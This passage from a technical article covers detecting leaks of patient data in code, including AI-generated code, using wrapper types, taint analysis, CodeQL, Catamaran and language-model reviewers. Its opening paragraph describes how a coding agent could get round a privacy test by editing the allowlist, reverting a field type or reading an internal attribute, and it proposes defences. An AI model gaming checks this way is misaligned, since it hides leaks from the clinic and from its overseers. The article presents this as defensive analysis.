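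An agent could also get round the test by adding its own file to `AGREED`, changing the field's type back to `str`, or reading Pydantic's internal `_secret_value` attribute. The clinic can make these harder by requiring a second person to approve any change to the test or the patient class, and by searching for the internal attribute too. For the other tools, the search terms are `privacy: .public` in Apple's logging, and `SafeArg.of` and `@SuppressWarnings` in Palantir's. The Scala library in *Safe string interpolation* accepts only types that someone has declared safe, and the compiler rejects a programmer's attempt to get round this by converting a value with `toString` first.

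The inconvenient step of unwrapping a secret is therefore useful when a model writes the code, because it leaves a call to search for. The vaultly library spares programmers that step, so a generated line that logs `config.db_password` contains no such call.

None of the studies of generated code discussed so far gave models the same tasks with both plain strings and wrapper types, so we can only guess how often a model would unwrap a value just to satisfy the compiler. The syft case hints that wrappers may also help when agents copy nearby code. The agents there copied the labels of neighbouring fields, which exposed the password. In a class where `name`, `email` and `diagnosis` are all `SecretStr`, the same habit would lead an agent to declare a new `allergies` field as `SecretStr` too, though it might equally copy a nearby `get_secret_value()`. A researcher could test this by planting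 canary values in both versions of the tasks and counting the leaks.

The clinic's search also doesn't show whether an agreed file uses the value properly. `database.py` has to unwrap the diagnosis to store it, and the database's error text can then expose it on the booking page without another call to `get_secret_value()`. Finding that leak requires tracing the value from the query to the error message, which is what taint analysis does.

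## Scanners and reviewers that look for leaks in finished code

A wrapper type stops protecting a sensitive value, such as a diagnosis, once the code unwraps it, but a scanner that uses taint analysis can still follow the value. The scanner traces the value from its source through the variables and functions that handle it, usually without running the program. If the value can reach a sink, such as a log or error message, the scanner reports the path.

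### Following the diagnosis through the code

Suppose someone at the clinic moves the text of the log line into a helper function:

```python
def summary(p):
    text = f"{p.number}, {p.diagnosis}"
    return text

def book(patient, slot, db, push, analytics):
    label = summary(patient)
    log.info("Booking %s", label)
    ...
```

A reviewer who reads only `book` sees a harmless label. Taint analysis finds the leak in five steps:

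1. The clinic marks the field `diagnosis` as a source and log calls as sinks.
2. `summary` reads `p.diagnosis`, so the scanner marks that value as tainted.
3. The value becomes part of `text`, which is now tainted too.
4. `summary` returns `text`, so the taint passes to `label` in `book`.
5. `log.info` receives `label`, and the scanner reports the path:

```
p.diagnosis → text → result of summary → label → log.info
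```

The scanner analyses code without running it, so it also checks error handlers that no test reaches. It stops tracking a value at a sanitiser, which is an operation, such as a masking function, that someone has marked as making data safe. If that function has a bug, the scanner misses the resulting leak.

The original booking function is harder to analyse because its log call passes the whole `patient` object, and the code that reads `diagnosis` is generated by `@dataclass` and doesn't appear in the source. The clinic therefore has to mark every `Patient` object as a source. If the scanner then treats all fields of a tainted object as tainted, it will also flag code that logs only `patient.number`. *AndroByte* (Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off, in which cautious rules flag many safe flows and strict ones miss real leaks.

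Leaks through the database's error text are even harder to detect. The diagnosis goes into PostgreSQL in a query and comes back in an exception, but the scanner analyses the clinic's Python, not PostgreSQL. So someone has to add a rule that a database exception may contain the values in the query. Ordinary taint analysis also tracks copies of a value but not decisions based on it, so it would miss a line that sets `priority = "high"` for cancer patients.

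Khatun and colleagues try to avoid part of this manual work. Their tool for Android apps uses a language model, rather than a list, to recognise sinks, and it reached an F-score of 83 per cent on test apps. It still starts from a fixed list of Android functions that return personal data, such as the phone's location. A clinic's diagnoses come from its own database, so the functions that return them would not be on that list.

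### Guessing from variable names

CodeQL, the scanner that found the debug-mode problems in generated Python, has ready-made queries for leaks into logs. CodeQL's *Clear-text logging of sensitive information* rates the JavaScript query's precision as "high", and the Python query has the same rating. Precision is the share of reported leaks that are real, so it doesn't account for leaks the query misses. The rating is also a label, not a measured rate.

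The developers of a general scanner can't know the clinic's field names in advance, so the query guesses. CodeQL's *Module HeuristicNames* contains patterns for names that suggest passwords, secrets, certificates, account information or private data. Under the rule in CodeQL's *Predicate HeuristicNames::nameIndicatesSensitiveData*, a name counts as sensitive if it matches one of these patterns and none of the patterns for harmless data, such as hashed or encrypted values. A much simplified version looks like this:

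```python
import re

def looks_sensitive(name):
    return bool(re.search(r"password|secret|token|diagnosis", name)
                and not re.search(r"hash|encrypt", name))
```

| Variable | Content | Result of the check | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `diagnosis` | breast cancer | Sensitive | Correct |
| `condition` | breast cancer | Not sensitive | Missed leak |
| `unhashed_password` | a readable password | Not sensitive, because the name contains "hash" | Missed leak |
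| `token_count` | 512 | Sensitive | False alarm |
| `password_changed` | True | Sensitive | False alarm |

CodeQL's real patterns are more elaborate, and its developers keep adjusting them. In *Shared*, contributor geoffw0 (2026) proposed seven small changes in May 2026 to find "more true and less false" sources, and expected none of them to have a big effect alone. Longer patterns can fix individual rows of the table. But `condition` may hold an illness in one program and the state of a used bicycle in another, so any pattern will misclassify one of them.

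The clinic can improve CodeQL's Python query by using *Module CleartextLoggingCustomizations* to add its own sources, sinks and sanitisers. If the clinic uses wrapper types, it can declare every call to `get_secret_value()` a source, whatever the variable is called.

### Catamaran's search of Android logs

Catamaran, which Hou and colleagues built to find personal data in Android logs, combines two methods. The dynamic method runs each app on a simulated phone for five minutes while another program taps through its screens. The phone holds known values, including a test email address and phone number, and Catamaran searches the logs for them. It also searches for hashed copies and approximate locations, which a search for the exact text would miss.

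The dynamic part found personal data in the logs of 233 of 3,885 apps, or 6 per cent. It counted 7,485 occurrences, nearly half of which were locations. Android's shared log contained 97 per cent of the occurrences, and the rest were in files. The number of apps is more informative than the number of occurrences, because an app that logs the phone's position every few seconds adds an occurrence each time.

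The static part examines code that may not run during those five minutes. It needs no list of sources. Instead, it reconstructs the fixed text of each log statement and puts a placeholder wherever the app would insert a value, for example:

```
name and email : [value], [value]
```

A language model then checks whether the text around the placeholder suggests one of ten types of personal data. From 300,073 such texts, GPT-4o-mini selected 5,058, and the stronger o3-mini narrowed these to 2,572. Two people reviewed the remaining texts and confirmed 1,788, in 932 of 3,994 apps (23 per cent). This is much higher than the 6 per cent from the dynamic part, partly because the app may never execute some of those statements or may mask the value first.

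The other 784 texts, three in ten of the final selection, count as false alarms, although some may be real leaks because the reviewers discarded ambiguous cases. The two models together wrongly selected about 0.26 per cent of the harmless texts. Real leaks were so rare that even this small error rate made false alarms a large share of the selection.

Missed leaks are harder to estimate. In a random sample of 1,000 texts, GPT-4o-mini missed four leaks and o3-mini missed two. Hou and colleagues conclude that few leaks escaped, but four misses is a lot compared with the seven true positives they count in the sample. At the same rate, GPT-4o-mini would have missed about 1,200 leaks in the full set. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from a few hundred to about 3,000.

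Catamaran would probably miss the clinic's leak, because the fixed text "Booking [value] for [value]" doesn't show what the values are. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Catamaran would also miss "Diagnosis: [value]", because its ten data types include email addresses, phone numbers and device identifiers but no medical data or passwords.

The tool is more useful for finding leaks in code that the clinic didn't write. It traced log statements to 97 software libraries. One of them, from the notification company OneSignal, apparently logged email addresses in 51 apps. A clinic that uses such a library for its reminders could leak addresses even if its own code never logs them.

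### Language models as reviewers of logging code

A language model can read a whole function and doesn't need a list of names. Yuan and colleagues tested eight models on their 101 real logging problems. Each model had to decide whether the code had a problem, classify the problem by category and pattern, and write a repair.

Average accuracy on the categories ranged from 12.9 to 52.5 per cent, depending on the model and the information in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 did best, when the prompt included the description from the original issue report. A reviewer looking for unknown leaks would have no such description, and from the code alone DeepSeek-V3 was right in 41.6 per cent of cases.

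The models did worst on improper redaction, where the code logs sensitive data without masking it or masks it badly. Given only the code, seven of the eight models scored below 20 per cent in this category. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models detect a visible password more easily than a missing protective step.

However, these scores measure whether the model chose the right category, not whether it detected the leak, and the categories overlap. GPT-4.1-nano scored 87.2 per cent on "sensitive information exposure" and 10 per cent on "improper redaction", as one would expect if it gave nearly every leak the same label. DeepSeek-V3 attempted a repair in all 101 cases, so it apparently detected a problem even in the ones it miscategorised.

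All 101 pieces of code had a problem, so a model that always answered "yes" would have found every one. The study doesn't measure how often the models flag safe code, so it can't show that DeepSeek-V3 is a perfect detector.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that models are less reliable at repairing problems than at detecting them. They base this mainly on how closely the repairs resembled the developers' own, with average similarity between 18.8 and 69.3 per cent. But a correct repair can look quite different from the developer's. Two of the researchers checked DeepSeek-V3's 101 repairs by hand and judged 84 effective. The much smaller DeepSeek-R1-32b offered only 36 repairs in the setting they checked, and they judged 27 effective. The evidence for weak repair is therefore much stronger for the small model than for the large one.

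A high similarity score can also hide a flaw in a repair. One program printed customers' names, addresses and Polish national identification numbers. The developer masked everything, while the model left the last four digits of the identification number readable, yet the two repairs scored 92.8 per cent for similarity. A Polish number begins with the date of birth and ends with a check digit, so anyone who knows the customer's date of birth can calculate the one digit that remains unknown. Yuan and colleagues describe the partial mask as common industry practice.

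None of the eight models dates from 2026. Newer ones probably do better, but a fair test would have to include clean code.

### Matching code to articles of the GDPR

Detecting GDPR violations is a broader task than finding log lines that leak data. Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *GDPR-Bench-Android*, collected 1,951 violations from 15 open-source projects and labelled each with the article it breaches. They tested eight language models, a rule-based scanner, a model that first looks up similar cases, and an agent that can search the code.

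| Task | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name one violated article, given the lines concerned | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.60% |
| Name one violated article, given a whole file | The agent, built on GPT-4o | 17.38% |
| Name all violated articles for a piece of code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.75% (macro-F1) |

The rule-based scanner scored only 1.86 per cent on the first task because its rules check for problems such as a missing consent check, which are rarely visible in a few isolated lines. The last score is low partly because macro-F1 weights every article equally, and some articles appear only once in the collection.

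A program that always answered "Article 6" might beat the agent's file-level score, because Article 6, which requires a lawful basis for processing, accounts for 22.66 per cent of the violations. Ran and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The collection also differs from a clinic's software. Ran and colleagues deliberately included spyware because its violations are clear, and more than half of the cases come from a single surveillance tool. As in the logging study, every example is a violation, so the scores don't measure how often a method would flag lawful code as a violation.

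Some labels are debatable too. One marks a line that opens a phone's camera as a breach of Article 32 because it "does not document the processing activities". Article 32 concerns security, and the duty to keep such records is in Article 30, so a model that correctly disagreed with this label would lose points.

### Reviewing pull requests at Microsoft

Aloraini and Haslam (2026), in *Surfacing Hidden Privacy Risks in Code*, report on a model that reviews code changes at Microsoft before developers merge them. It looks for "default grant access", where a program lets people see data unless a developer has explicitly blocked them. The page where the clinic's staff read the logs could have this flaw:

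```python
def may_read_logs(user):
    if user.role == "receptionist":
        return False
    return True
```

If the clinic later adds a role for outside contractors, those contractors can read the logs immediately. No single line of the function is wrong, and whether the function is a mistake depends on who should have access to the logs.

Microsoft first gave the model a fixed prompt, which caused many false alarms. It then added a search step that supplies relevant examples from a collection based on known incidents. In a test on nine production repositories with more than 183,000 methods (functions that belong to a class), the new version found over twice as many confirmed problems. The false-alarm rate did not improve significantly, and the results were especially noisy for TypeScript and C++.

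Aloraini and Haslam don't give the rate itself, so an outsider can't tell how much work the alarms cause. The result still matters because the tool runs on real code, most of which is presumably harmless. Examples of past incidents evidently help a model recognise more problems, but they don't show which of the clinic's roles should have access.

### What the code does not record

The following line sends a diagnosis to another organisation:

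```python
partner.send({"patient": patient.number, "diagnosis": patient.diagnosis})
```

A scanner reports the same path from source to sink whoever `partner` is. If `partner` is the laboratory that examines Maria Keller's tissue sample, it needs the diagnosis. If it is a company that studies the market for cancer drugs, the clinic probably needs Maria's permission to send it. The address is in a settings file, and the reason for sending the data is in a contract or in somebody's memory.

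Ran and colleagues give an even shorter example, a call that reads a phone's device identifier. The call may be there to protect a company's phones or to track people without their consent. They admit that their labels have a related weakness, since a consent form elsewhere in the software could make a flagged line lawful.

Even a model that found the partner's name and guessed its business couldn't learn from the code what Maria agreed to. The clinic has to write that down, for instance as a list of permitted flows:

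```
diagnosis → patient database             allowed, for treatment
diagnosis → laboratory                   allowed, for treatment
diagnosis → log, analytics, notification forbidden
```

This makes scanning much easier, because the scanner only has to compare each path with the list. In his 2025 talk *Harnessing LLMs for Scalable Data Minimization*, de Bourcy proposes a similar division of labour. Coding agents map where data goes and draft changes that remove it from logs, while people decide what the organisation may use the data for. In his small example, an agent finds that an app stores phone numbers in a database and a temporary cache but logs only a user ID. He warns of false positives, though he gives no error rates, and recommends comparing the agent's map with the real logs.

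The next table compares what the clinic has to supply before each kind of reviewer can find a leak:

| What the review depends on | Scanner | Model reviewer | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which values are sensitive | A list, wrapper types or name patterns | Little for `diagnosis`, an explanation for `notes` | Little for `diagnosis`, an explanation for `notes` |
| How data moves and leaves | Rules for unusual libraries and sinks | The code of any functions defined elsewhere | Time to read that code, and knowledge of traps such as `@dataclass` |
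| Who may receive the data, and why | A rule for each permitted flow | A written policy | A written policy, or a colleague to ask |

A scanner needs the most preparation but applies its rules the same way to every change. A model reviewer needs less preparation and can notice that `condition` holds an illness, but it may judge the same code differently on another day. Human reviewers can find out what nobody has written down, but Ouatiti and colleagues found that they seldom comment on logging.

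It therefore makes sense for the clinic to run the scanner on every change and use a model to look for sensitive values missing from the scanner's list. The developer should spend her own time on flows that neither the list nor the policy covers. If she asks the practice manager which party receives the data from `partner.send` and adds the answer to the list, the scanner can check that flow in every later change.
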